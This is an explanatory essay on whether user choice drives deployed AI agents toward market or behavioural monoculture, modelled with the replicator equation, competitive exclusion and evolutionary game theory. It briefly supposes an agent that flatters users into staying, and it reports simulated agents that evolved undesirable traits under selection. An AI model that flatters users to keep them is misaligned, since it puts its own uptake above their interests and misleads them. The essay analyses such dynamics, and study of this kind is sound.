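# Does user demand drive deployed AI agents toward monoculture? What replicator dynamics predict

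## How user choice becomes a replicator equation

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user, such as fixing code, answering customers' mail or booking travel. People choose among agents roughly as they choose other software. They keep one that works, drop one that disappoints, and ask colleagues which one they use. If this goes on for years, does everyone end up using the same agent?

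Biologists and economists typically model processes of this kind with the replicator equation, in which variants that do better than average gain share and the rest lose it. A quick reading of the equation suggests that user demand drives deployed agents toward monoculture, partly because of the equation itself and partly because of assumptions people tend to add without noticing. The easiest way to separate the two is to build the equation up from what users do.

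A variant is a version of an agent that users can adopt. It consists of a model and its prompt, tools and settings, so the same model with different standing instructions is a different variant. A provider is the organisation that builds, updates and withdraws variants. The share x_i of variant i is the fraction of users (or of use) that it holds, and all shares add up to 1. Its fitness f_i is the rate at which it gains users per existing user. Fitness need not match how good the agent is, since an agent that flatters people into staying has high fitness whether or not it helps them.

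### From copying to the equation

In a simple example, three coding agents, A, B and C, have 70, 20 and 10 percent of users. A completes 50 percent of the tasks its users give it, B completes 60 percent and C completes 80 percent. About once a week, each user picks another user at random and compares their agents' success rates. If the other user's agent does better, the first user switches to it with a probability equal to the difference in success rates. An A user who meets a C user therefore switches with probability 0.3.

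In the first week, C takes 2.1 percentage points of the market from A (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3) and 0.4 points from B. B takes 1.4 points from A. Overall, C gains 2.5 points, B gains 1.0 and A loses 3.5.

There is a shorter way to get these numbers. The average success rate across all users is 55 percent. C is 0.25 above that average, and 0.25 times C's share of 0.1 is 0.025, the same 2.5 points. It works for A and B too, and the reason is simple. Between any two variants i and j, users only ever move toward the better one, and they do so at the rate x_i x_j times the gap. The net flow from j to i is therefore x_i x_j (f_i − f_j), with a minus sign taking care of the case where i is worse. Add this up over every j. Because the shares sum to 1, what remains is

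dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

where f̄ is the average fitness, each variant's fitness weighted by its share. This is the replicator equation.

Sandholm (2007) gives this derivation in the survey *Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls the users' behaviour pairwise proportional imitation, and points out that users don't need to know any agent's market share. The factor x_i appears because a randomly chosen person is more likely to be using a popular agent.

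This example used success rates as fitness. In a market where everyone already has an agent, the number of users of variant i grows at the rate f_i − f̄, not f_i, but adding the same amount to every f_i changes nothing because the equation contains only differences in fitness. A growing market gives the same equation more directly. If each user of variant i brings in new users at the rate f_i, the number of its users grows at that rate and the whole market grows at the rate f̄, so the variant's share changes at the rate f_i − f̄.

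Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the equation by that second route in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They had animals in mind, but they also allowed for individuals who switch to whatever is doing well. Schuster and Sigmund named the equation in 1983, according to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003). *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) applies it to the uptake of AI itself, with three strategies in place of rival products: using no AI, using it to complement one's own skills, and using it as a substitute for them. In this model, both ways of using AI beat abstaining, and substitution can invade a population of complementers.

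*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996) gives a reason to switch in exact proportion to the gap, though this may look too neat for real people. The paper considers a person who sees one other person's latest result and remembers nothing older. Among rules that never lower the expected payoff, whatever the options are like, the best is to copy only people who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

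The more obvious rule, copying anyone who did better, can go wrong when results are noisy. Suppose a steady agent always delivers work worth 30 points, while an erratic one delivers 100 points four times in ten and otherwise nothing. The erratic agent is better on average, 40 against 30, but it loses six comparisons out of ten. Users who copy every winner therefore drift toward the steady agent, and a very large population still converges on one agent, but the worse one. Under the proportional rule (with the gap divided by 100 to give a probability), a user of the steady agent who meets a user of the erratic one switches with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the other user switches with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The difference, 0.10, equals the 10-point difference in average quality divided by 100.

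Schlag's argument is about the rule people should use, and they may not actually use it. But Schlag also describes another rule that leads to the same dynamics and is easy to follow. Users look only at their own latest result, and the worse it was, the more likely they are to copy whomever they happen to meet.

### Choices that come in steps

Actual decisions often arrive in lumps, at a monthly renewal or a yearly procurement round. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, set out several step-by-step versions. In the simplest, each share gets multiplied by one plus the variant's fitness over the step, and then all of them are rescaled to sum to 1:

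new x_i = x_i (1 + δ f_i) / (1 + δ f̄)

Here δ is the length of the step. Computer scientists call this update linear multiplicative weights. An exponential form uses the multiplier exp(δ f_i) instead. As δ approaches zero, both become the replicator equation.

Multiplicative weights began as a method for a single decision-maker, and *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* notes that the shares can equally be one player's probabilities of picking each option. A company that splits its tasks among several agents, and each month shifts more of them to the agents that did well, follows roughly the same equation even with no other users to copy.

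Long steps can keep the shares from settling. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study a game with two options, each of which gets worse as more people choose it. In the continuous equation the shares settle at a fixed mix, and under linear multiplicative weights they settle there too, however long the step. Under exponential weights they stop settling once the step is long enough, and a still longer step makes them chaotic unless the two options are symmetric. Step-by-step imitation behaves like either linear or exponential weights, depending on where the fixed mix lies. When the shares fail to settle, it is because too many people leave the crowded option at once and then too many come back. This cannot happen if fitness is constant, because every step then moves the ratio of any two shares in the same direction.

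### What the derivation takes for granted

*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* lists most of the conditions for the replicator equation: no mutation, no randomness, and an infinitely large, well-mixed population. For users choosing agents, the full conditions are as follows.

- People find agents only by copying current users. An agent with no users stays at zero however good it is.
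- Users mix at random, so that each is equally likely to meet, and copy, every other. A law firm in Leeds learns from a game studio in Seoul as readily as from the firm next door.
- The population is very large. Hofbauer and Sigmund need this (or an average over many populations) to treat shares as smooth functions of time. In a small population chance alone can remove a variant, which biologists call drift. Schlag proves that the random process stays close to the deterministic one over any fixed number of rounds if the population is big enough, but this is no guarantee about the very long run.
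- Copies are faithful. Someone who adopts a colleague's agent and then rewrites its prompt has made a different variant.
- Nobody introduces new variants, although providers do so constantly.

The outcome depends on the condition that users copy one another. Sandholm contrasts imitation with rules under which people assess the options directly, as they might with a free trial or a published benchmark. Under one such rule, the logit rule, a user who reconsiders picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(f_i/η), where η measures how noisy the judgement is. If the three coding agents keep the same fixed success rates and η is 0.1, the market settles at about 84 percent for C, 11 percent for B and 4 percent for A. Less noise would push C closer to 100 percent, but with any noise the weaker agents keep some users. Users also find an agent that starts with none. Hofbauer and Sigmund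 get a similar effect in the replicator equation itself by adding a steady trickle of newcomers to every variant, which prevents any share from falling to zero.

The list does not include fixed fitness, the assumption that a variant's fitness changes neither with time nor with any variant's share, because the derivation never used it. Taylor and Jonker defined fitness from the start as a function of the state of the whole population, and the flows between A, B and C add up in the same way even if the success rates change next week. The version with constant fitness is older, and *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* traces it to the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher.

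Fixed fitness is a strong assumption for AI agents. It rules out agents that become more useful as colleagues adopt them, agents that slow down under load, and providers that use data from an agent's users to improve it. If fitness is fixed and the conditions above hold, the best variant present at the start takes the whole market, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. Without fixed fitness, we can't tell from the replicator equation alone whether the market will concentrate.

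### Two meanings of monoculture

In a market monoculture, one variant holds nearly all use. The effective number of variants measures how close a market is to this state. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so it equals 1 when one variant holds the whole market. For three variants with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.54, so the effective number is about 1.9. That market is slightly more concentrated than one split evenly between two variants.

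The effective number measures diversity at one moment, so it can rise even while the market is moving toward monoculture. After the week of switching described earlier, A, B and C have shares of 66.5, 21 and 12.5 percent, and the effective number has risen to about 2.0. But if fitness stays fixed, C's share will keep growing toward 100 percent. Diversity rises temporarily because A loses share before C has grown enough to dominate.

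In a behavioural monoculture, the variants in use act alike, however many there are. Ten agents from ten companies, each with a tenth of the market, have an effective number of 10 but may all make the same mistake on the same input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses this kind of monoculture. Agents that run on the same or similar base models tend to share strategies, biases and blind spots, so a second agent used to check the first may fail where the first one did.

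Agents that share a base model can still behave very differently, though. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of twenty agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before each task. Altered copies of successful agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents ended up nearly always right in a market with fines for wrong answers to arithmetic problems, but nearly always wrong in one with charges for the length of the output. Counting base models or brands is therefore no substitute for measuring what the agents do.

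### What users select

Training is a different process from evolution, though it also improves a model by many small steps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal weights during training, to the development of a single organism. Natural selection corresponds to decisions made outside the model, by developers, consumers and regulators, about which models people keep using, copy or ban. The replicator equation for user choice covers only this outer process, in which finished variants with frozen weights gain and lose share.

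Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, describes a frozen model as one with fixed weights, which makes it a single unchanging function from a text to probabilities for the next word. A new prompt changes only the function's input, while fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) changes the function itself. Here a variant includes its prompt, so either change makes a new variant. A provider also makes a new variant when it replaces the model behind an unchanged product name, even if no user notices. Usage figures by product name can therefore combine data from several successive variants.

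Selection can also act on lineages. A lineage is all the variants that descend, by copying and modification, from one founder. Traits can build up along a lineage only if there is variation, heredity and differential propagation. Pilgrim and colleagues take these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and researchers dispute how far deployed AI meets them. The replicator equation needs only a set of differing variants and users who copy one another. But counting lineages instead of variants can completely change the answer. In eight of the ten runs in which Pilgrim and colleagues charged for output length, all twenty agents at the end descended from a single founder. In those runs, the effective number is 20 if each agent's prompt counts as its own variant, but 1 if lineages are counted.

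## What the equation predicts when each agent's quality is fixed

Suppose three new agents, P, Q and R, each start with a third of the market. The number of people using P grows at a rate of 0.10 a week, the number using Q at 0.08 and the number using R at 0.05, and these rates never change. Under the replicator equation, P ends up with the whole market.

The proof is short. Divide both sides of the equation by x_i. The left side becomes the slope of ln x_i, and the right side becomes f_i − f̄. Do the same for a second variant j and subtract. The average f̄ cancels, which leaves

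d/dt ln(x_i / x_j) = f_i − f_j

The right side is constant, so the logarithm of the ratio follows a straight line. The ratio itself is therefore

x_i(t) / x_j(t) = [x_i(0) / x_j(0)] × exp((f_i − f_j) t)

If m is the fittest variant, then f_i − f_m is negative for every other variant i, so x_i/x_m shrinks toward zero. Since x_m can't exceed 1, x_i must shrink toward zero too. The shares add up to 1, so x_m tends to 1. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) gives essentially this proof. The proof holds whenever the fittest variant starts with any share of users, even one in a million.

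After 52 weeks, the ratio of Q's share to P's is exp(−1.04), or 0.353, and the ratio of R's share to P's is exp(−2.6), or 0.074. P's share is then 1/(1 + 0.353 + 0.074), or about 70 percent.

| Week | P | Q | R | Average growth rate | Effective number of variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.077 | 3.0 |
| 26 | 53.6% | 31.8% | 14.6% | 0.086 | 2.4 |
| 52 | 70.0% | 24.8% | 5.2% | 0.092 | 1.8 |
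| 104 | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 0.098 | 1.3 |
| 230 | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 0.100 | 1.0 |

R loses most of its share in the first year even though its number of users grows more than 13-fold. Q's share rises slightly at first, to 33.8 percent in week 8, because the average growth rate starts below Q's 0.08.

No real market could keep growing by 10 percent a week for 230 weeks, but if all three growth rates fall by the same amount, every share in the table stays the same.

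### How long dominance takes

P needs about 230 weeks, or nearly four and a half years, to reach 99 percent. Displacing Q takes almost all of that time, since R is nearly gone by the end of the second year. For two agents that start with equal shares, the time the better one takes to reach 99 percent is ln 99 (about 4.6) divided by the gap in fitness, so halving the gap doubles the time. With a gap of 0.01 a week, it would take nearly nine years, which is longer than providers are likely to keep a model on sale.

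The starting share matters much less, because it enters only through its logarithm. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (Krug, 2018) gives the time for a fitter type to spread from one individual to all but one of a population of N as 2 ln(N − 1)/s, where s is the gap. With a million users and a gap of 0.02 a week, this is about 1,380 weeks, or 26 years. With ten million users, it is 31 years.

How quickly the best agent becomes dominant depends on the gap in growth rates, which depends on how often people reconsider as well as on how good the agents are. In the earlier example of the coding agents A, B and C, users compared agents weekly, and the success rates of the best two differed by 20 percentage points. C would reach a 99 percent share in about 27 weeks. If the same users compared agents only once a quarter, it would take just under seven years.

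Epidemiologists use the straight line in the proof to measure how fast one variant of a virus replaces another. They plot the logarithm of the ratio of the two variants' frequencies against time and measure the slope. Valaška and Boďová (2026), in *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition*, did this for Covid in the United Kingdom and found a slope of 0.107 a day when Delta replaced Alpha and 0.237 a day when Omicron BA.1 replaced Delta. At those slopes, a variant goes from 5 to 95 percent in about 55 and 25 days, respectively. P would need 294 weeks to do the same against Q alone.

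Anyone with usage figures could estimate the fitness gap between two agents in this way, but recording delays can make the slope misleading. Valaška and Boďová show that if growth rates are constant, a delay in recording one variant shifts the line but doesn't change its slope. If growth rates change, the slope can be wrong even though the points still lie close to a line. Suppose the growth rates of P and Q both fall by 0.001 every week, and P's figures come out four weeks late. A reader of the published figures would then be comparing P's growth four weeks ago with Q's growth now. The points would lie on a perfectly straight line with a slope of 0.024, although the true gap is 0.02.

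Fixed fitness can still be a fair approximation over short periods. Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested several models on real-time forecasts, including one that gives each variant a fixed growth advantage.

### Rising averages and competitive exclusion

As users move to fitter agents, average fitness goes up. Each f_i is constant, so the average can change only through the shares:

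df̄/dt = Σ f_i (dx_i/dt) = Σ x_i f_i (f_i − f̄) = Σ x_i (f_i − f̄)²

The last step subtracts f̄ times Σ x_i (f_i − f̄), which changes nothing because that sum is zero. The result is the variance of fitness across users. In the example, the variance is 0.00042 at the start, so the average growth rate of 0.077 rises by about 0.0004 in the first week. By week 52, most users have already left the weaker agents, and the average rises less than half as fast.

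This is a simple version of R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930). Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, explains why the theorem requires fixed or nearly fixed fitness. If the agents themselves change, the equation gains a second term, the average change in their fitness, weighted by share. Suppose all three growth rates fall by 0.001 a week as the novelty wears off. Average fitness then falls by about 0.0006 a week, starting in the first week, even though users are still moving to the better agents.

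Baez also proves a version that holds under such changes. The sum of (dx_i/dt)²/x_i, which measures how fast the shares are moving, always equals the share-weighted variance of fitness. So if the replicator equation holds and shares hardly move, that variance must be small. One agent may have almost all the users, or several may be almost equally good at gaining them, so stable shares are not evidence of monoculture.

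In ecology, competitive exclusion means that two species living on the same limited resource can't coexist at constant numbers, because a species with even a slight advantage eventually displaces the other. For agents, the resource is users. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* together on a constant supply of food. *Paramecium caudatum* was ahead at first, but *Paramecium aurelia* recovered and drove it extinct. When Gause changed the food and water, *caudatum* survived.

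Exclusion is rare in the wild. Large numbers of plankton species share small regions of open sea and live on very few resources, which the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called the paradox of the plankton. Most proposed explanations drop one of the theorem's assumptions. For example, conditions may vary from place to place, or species may differ in how they use several resources. The mathematics is sound, so for agents, too, the question is which assumptions hold.

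### Ties, and gaps that change over time

If two variants have exactly the same fitness, the exponential in the proof equals 1 and the ratio of their shares never changes. If Q also grew at 0.10 a week, P and Q would displace R and split the market in their starting ratio. Starting shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent would end at 75, 25 and 0. In a finite population, chance can eventually remove one of the two remaining agents. Exact ties are unlikely, but a near tie looks the same for a very long time. With a fitness gap of 0.001 a week, the better of two agents with equal starting shares would take 88 years to reach 99 percent.

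Fitness may also vary over time for reasons unrelated to shares, such as an update or a price change. The averages still cancel in the proof, but (f_i − f_j)t becomes the sum of the weekly differences, and only that sum affects how the ratio of the two shares changes. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* gives the formula for virus variants whose growth rates vary. If P and Q split the market equally, and P's fitness is 0.02 a week higher than Q's for half a year and 0.02 lower for the next half, P's share rises from 50 percent to 63 and then returns to 50.

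A variant can be the best at every moment and still not take over. Suppose P and Q start with equal shares and P initially leads by 0.02 a week, but Q's provider keeps catching up, so the gap halves every 26 weeks. P's accumulated lead never exceeds 0.75, and its share levels off near 68 percent. A variant takes over completely only if its accumulated lead over every rival grows without limit.

One agent displaces another if its lead always stays above some minimum, even if the size of the lead depends on the shares. Hofbauer and Sigmund include a theorem that a variant disappears under the replicator equation if another variant is fitter at every possible mix of shares.

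### When new agents keep arriving

Now suppose a new agent arrives every 26 weeks, takes 1 percent of the market from the others in proportion to their shares, and has a growth rate 0.02 a week higher than the previous best agent's. S arrives in week 26 with a growth rate of 0.12, T in week 52 with 0.14, U in week 78 with 0.16, V in week 104 with 0.18, and so on.

P's share peaks at about 75 percent around week 80 and then falls. U takes the lead in week 150. S and T are both fitter than P but never lead. They peak at about 8 and 20 percent because even fitter agents overtake them before they finish displacing P. V passes U in week 179, and from then on a new agent takes the lead roughly every half year. None of P's successors holds much more than a third of the market, and the effective number of variants stays between 4 and 5.

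Biologists call this overlap clonal interference. Krug contrasts it with periodic selection, in which each beneficial mutation takes over before the next one appears. Which happens depends on how long a takeover takes compared with the time between arrivals. In Richard Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment, Krug estimates that a takeover takes about 2,000 times as long as the wait between beneficial mutations, and sequencing the bacteria revealed massive interference. In the agent example, a newcomer would need 460 weeks to go from a 1 percent share to 99 percent against a single rival 0.02 behind, but the next newcomer arrives after 26 weeks.

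A newcomer would need an advantage of about 0.35 a week to get that far in 26 weeks. The market would then be close to monoculture at the end of each half year, but with a different agent each time. Delta and Omicron BA.1 had larger advantages, about 0.75 and 1.7 a week, and each replaced its predecessor almost completely. Steady improvement by providers can therefore lead to either a market of several agents or one monoculture after another, depending on how large the improvements are and how fast users respond to them.

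Newcomers don't have to be better to keep a market mixed. Someone who adopts P and rewrites its prompt may end up with an agent that works like Q. If this happens at a small rate μ between every pair of variants, the equation becomes

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + μ Σ (x_j − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the other variants. This is a simple form of the replicator-mutator equation. (Population geneticists call this form the Crow–Kimura model.) Bratus and colleagues prove that the shares then settle at a single mix from any start, and that every variant keeps a positive share, provided that changes of this kind can eventually lead from any variant to any other.

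With the original P, Q and R and a rate of 0.001 a week, the market settles at shares of about 93, 5 and 2 percent. A rare variant's share is roughly the inflow divided by its disadvantage, so Q's is 0.001/0.02, or 5 percent, and R's is 0.001/0.05, or 2 percent. A rate of 0.01 a week gives 58, 27 and 15 percent, which is not a monoculture. A small gap in fitness therefore both slows P's rise and lowers its final share.

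If every copy of Q and R now in use began as a modified copy of P, all three variants belong to one lineage. Bratus and colleagues point out that selection in this model now acts on whole groups of related variants instead of on single types. The chemist Manfred Eigen called these groups quasispecies.

### The fittest agent need not be the most useful

The fixed-fitness theorem gives the market's limit but not how fast the market approaches it. P eventually takes the whole market whether its fitness lead is 0.2 or 0.0002 per week, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a market will concentrate before its agents go out of date.

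The theorem also doesn't imply that P is the most useful agent, because fitness is only the rate at which an agent gains users. Fisher's result has the same limitation, since the average that rises is the average rate of gaining users.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* models AI uptake and finds that the winning strategy, using AI as a substitute for one's own skills, does better only at first. Simulated populations that start with some people using AI to complement their skills keep more varied skills, so after 18 generations of learning they overtake populations that start with some substituters. Selection can also favour traits that the market does not directly reward, such as the undesirable traits that agents developed in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

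## What changes when an agent's appeal depends on how many people use it

An agent with higher fixed fitness stays ahead however many people use it. If fitness instead depends on the variants' shares of users (share-dependent fitness), an agent's lead can shrink, grow or reverse as users switch. The replicator equation doesn't change, but it no longer always leads to monoculture.

### Two agents and three outcomes

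Suppose J and K are the only agents on the market. J has a basic appeal of 1.0 and K of 0.8, meaning that these would be their fitnesses, per month, if shares had no effect. With x as J's share, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_J − f_K)

so J gains users whenever it is the fitter of the two at that moment. If shares have no effect, the gap is always 0.2, and J goes from half the market to 99 percent in 23 months.

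Now suppose crowding lowers each agent's fitness by 0.5 times its own share. The gap becomes

f_J − f_K = (1.0 − 0.5x) − (0.8 − 0.5(1 − x)) = 0.7 − x

J gains users when its share is below 70 percent and loses them when it is above. The market therefore settles at 70/30 as long as both agents start with some users. At that split, both agents have a fitness of 0.65, so nobody gains by switching.

If network effects instead add 0.5 times an agent's own share to its fitness, J's fitness exceeds K's by x − 0.3, where x is J's share. J now wins only if it starts above 30 percent. From 35 percent, it reaches 99 percent in 15 months. From 25 percent, it falls to 1 percent in 19 months, even though its basic appeal is higher than K's.

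| J's share at the start | J's final share, no share effect | With crowding | With network effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Hofbauer and Sigmund show that when the fitness of two variants depends linearly on their shares, there are only three generic outcomes: one variant dominates, both coexist, or the initial shares determine which one takes over.

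The share effect has to be larger than the gap in basic appeal to change the outcome. With a crowding effect of 0.1, J is still fitter than K at every share and takes the whole market. With 0.25, the market settles at 90 percent J and 10 percent K, and with 1.0 at 60/40. J also takes the whole market with a network effect of 0.1, but at 0.25 it does so only if it starts with more than 10 percent.

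A newcomer can enter the crowded market much more easily than the one with network effects. Under network effects, a newcomer with 1 percent of the market needs a basic appeal above 1.49 to gain on J, which has a basic appeal of 1.0 and the other 99 percent of the market. In the crowded 70/30 market, a newcomer only needs to beat 0.65, the fitness of both J and K at those shares. An agent with a basic appeal of 0.7 can therefore enter, even though J and K both have higher basic appeal. The market then settles at about 67 percent for J, 27 percent for K and 7 percent for the newcomer.

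Average fitness no longer has to rise either. As J goes from 50 to 70 percent in the crowded market, average fitness climbs from 0.65 to 0.66 and then falls back to 0.65. People who switch to J late still gain, but they make J worse for everyone already using it. Under network effects, average fitness ends at 1.3 if K wins, compared with 1.5 if J wins. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that evolution is not generally a form of optimisation.

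### Where these effects could come from

The simplest form of crowding is slow service. If many people send tasks to the same agent, they may wait longer or run into usage limits. This kind of crowding probably doesn't last, since a provider with more customers can pay for more servers.

Copying may be a more lasting reason for an agent to lose appeal as more people use it. A trading agent that spots a mispriced share earns less once thousands of copies spot it too, and an agent that writes striking job applications stops being useful when every applicant sends the same letter. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) describes a common pattern in biology and economics in which a strategy's relative advantage typically dissipates once everyone uses it.

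Agents could have network effects because software companies have more reason to connect their products to an agent with many users, and colleagues who use the same agent can exchange prompts and finished workflows. Providers can also use data from an agent's users to improve it. In some older markets, popularity may have locked users into a product, but these cases are disputed.

Crowding protects K only if J's users reduce J's fitness more than they reduce K's, by a margin larger than J's 0.2 advantage. Suppose J and K are trading agents that follow the same strategy, so that each loses 0.5 times their combined share. That share is always 1, so both lose 0.5, the gap stays at 0.2, and J takes the whole market. A behavioural monoculture therefore removes a force that would otherwise keep the market mixed. Network effects can cancel in the same way. If every integration works with every agent,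 J's popularity helps K as much as it helps J.

### What the folk theorem says

With more than two variants, the Nash equilibrium is a starting point for finding where a market could settle. In a market of agents, it is a mix of shares at which no variant, used or unused, has higher fitness than the average. A strict Nash equilibrium is always a monoculture in which every other variant would have lower fitness than the incumbent.

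Hofbauer and Sigmund give the link to the replicator equation as four statements, which people in the field call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, a mix at which the shares stop changing.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is a stable equilibrium, so the market returns to it after a small disturbance.
- If a market starts with every variant in use and its shares converge to some mix, that mix is a Nash equilibrium.
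- If markets that start close enough to a rest point always stay close to it, that rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The converse of each of the four statements is false, and J and K provide most of the counterexamples. Under fixed fitness, a market in which everyone uses K is a rest point, because there are no J users to copy, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. Under crowding, the 70/30 market is a stable equilibrium but not a strict one. Under network effects, 30/70 is a Nash equilibrium, with a fitness of 1.15 for both agents, but any small change in the shares moves the market away from it. A counterexample for the third statement is a newcomer that exactly matches the incumbent while nobody uses it and beats it as soon as anybody does. The incumbent's monoculture is then a Nash equilibrium, but no market with both agents in use converges to it.

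The second statement means that a strict monoculture survives small disturbances once the market is there. It doesn't predict monoculture, because a strict monoculture may not exist, and in the crowded market none does. If several exist, as under network effects, the statement doesn't determine which one the market will reach. The last two statements narrow down where a market can come to rest, but the resting place may be a mix, and they don't guarantee that the market comes to rest at all.

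*The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (Biggar and Shames, 2023) summarises earlier research with a stronger claim, that a single state attracts nearby states if and only if it is a strict pure equilibrium. That would mean that only monocultures are stable. The crowded 70/30 market shows that the claim can't always hold when all users form one population. It does hold when separate populations adapt to each other, and the strongest theorem in favour of collapse also applies to that case.

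### Two populations that adapt to each other

Suppose buyers choose between agents B1 and B2, sellers choose between S1 and S2, and the chosen agents negotiate deals. Each deal is worth the same to both sides, and its value depends on how well the two agents work together.

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| B2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has a mixed equilibrium, where half of the buyers use B1, a third of the sellers use S1, and all four agents have a fitness of 1.0. But if B1's share rises to 51 percent, S1's fitness rises to 1.004 and S2's falls to 0.998. Sellers then move to S1, which makes B1 better for buyers, and as buyers move to B1, S1 becomes even better for sellers. This continues until everyone uses B1 and S1. If B1's share falls slightly instead, everyone ends up using B2 and S2.

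Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, prove that in nearly all games of this type, with any number of variants on each side, each population ends up using a single variant from almost every start. The exceptional starts have zero volume, so a start drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them. Their model applies a step-by-step version of the replicator equation to each side. It assumes that payoffs lie between 1 − s and 1 + s for some s below 1, and that no two payoffs in the same row or column are equal.

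Mixed equilibria exist in this game, but the proof shows that they are unstable. Mehta and colleagues first show that the shares always converge to some rest point, so they cannot cycle. Next they show that a mix can pass their stability test only if fixing one side on any single variant from its mix leaves the other side indifferent among all the variants in its own. That requires equal payoffs within a row or column, which the assumptions rule out, so only pure outcomes pass. Finally, they show that the set of starting points leading to unstable rest points has zero volume. Such starting points do exist in the example, where a small surplus of buyers on B1 can offset a small shortage of sellers on S1, but only if the two balance exactly.

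The theorem contradicted an earlier argument about the same model. In *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), Chastain, Livnat and colleagues had described sexual reproduction as a coordination game between genes. Each gene is a player, its variants are the player's options, and every gene receives the same payoff, the fitness of the organism. Chastain and colleagues wanted to know whether selection ends with a single variant of each gene, as it often had in earlier simulations.

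Chastain and colleagues proved that, for random payoffs, the expected number of equilibria with k surviving variants on each side is at least 2(mn/4k²)^k, where m and n are the numbers of variants at the start. If each side starts with 20 variants, the expected number of equilibria in which five survive on each side is at least 2,048. They concluded that little genetic diversity is lost at equilibrium.

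The count of mixed equilibria is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion about diversity, because mixed equilibria can vastly outnumber pure ones and still attract almost no starting points. Mehta and colleagues quote a commentary by geneticists who already doubted that selection could keep such a mix stable but knew of no formal proof. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, later confirmed and extended the link between gene frequencies and multiplicative weights, so evolution can still be described as a game, but they revised what the link implies about convergence and fitness.

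For deployed agents, the theorem covers only a narrow case, in which there are two separate groups of users and both sides share payoffs equally. Real buyers and sellers, however, also disagree about price. A pure outcome means one variant per side, so a market that ends with B1 and S1 still contains two agents. Mehta and colleagues point out that mutation can preserve diversity that selection would destroy. Edited prompts and new releases can do the same among agents.

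### The same payoffs in one population

Suppose each user has a draft checked by the agent of another user picked at random, and the check finds errors only if the two agents differ. Each pairing is worth 1 to both users if their agents differ and 0 if they are identical. With two agents available, each one's fitness equals the other's market share. The rarer agent is always fitter, so the market settles at 50/50.

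If the payoffs stay the same but writers and checkers are two separate populations instead of one, the 50/50 mix becomes unstable. When slightly more writers use one agent, checkers move to the other, which leads still more writers to choose the first. Eventually all writers use one agent and all checkers use the other.

*The Complexity of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and colleagues, 2014) studies the one-population case, in which two variants that meet receive the same payoff, and that payoff depends on the pair. The model comes from genetics, where each animal carries two copies of a gene. If animals with two different copies are fittest, both versions of the gene survive, a result that goes back to the geneticist Kalmus in 1945. When payoffs are random, diversity is guaranteed to survive with probability at least one third, however many variants there are. In those cases, every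 variant earns more when it meets some other variant than when it meets itself, so a population with only one variant is unstable.

The same paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide from a table of payoffs whether a stable mix exists, so no known method is fast on every large table. Even someone who knew exactly how well each pair of a few hundred agents worked together might be unable to tell whether the market could stay mixed.

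### Markets that never settle

Every market discussed so far settles into a steady state, but markets in general need not. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* cites results suggesting that no dynamics can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

Suppose three bidding agents compete in auctions, and each exploits a weakness in one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. When most people use the rock agent, the paper agent gains users. Once paper is common, scissors gains users, and then rock does again. All three do equally well at one particular mix of users, and the swings around that mix may shrink, persist or grow.

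The answer depends on how winnings compare with losses. Write b₁, b₂ and b₃ for what the winner gains in the three pairings, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ for what the loser loses. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the condition in terms of the determinant of the payoff matrix A, which works out as

det A = b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃

If it is positive, the market settles at the mix as long as all three agents are in use at the start. If it is zero, the shares repeat the same cycle forever. If it is negative, the swings grow, and the market gets closer and closer to a monoculture of each agent in turn.

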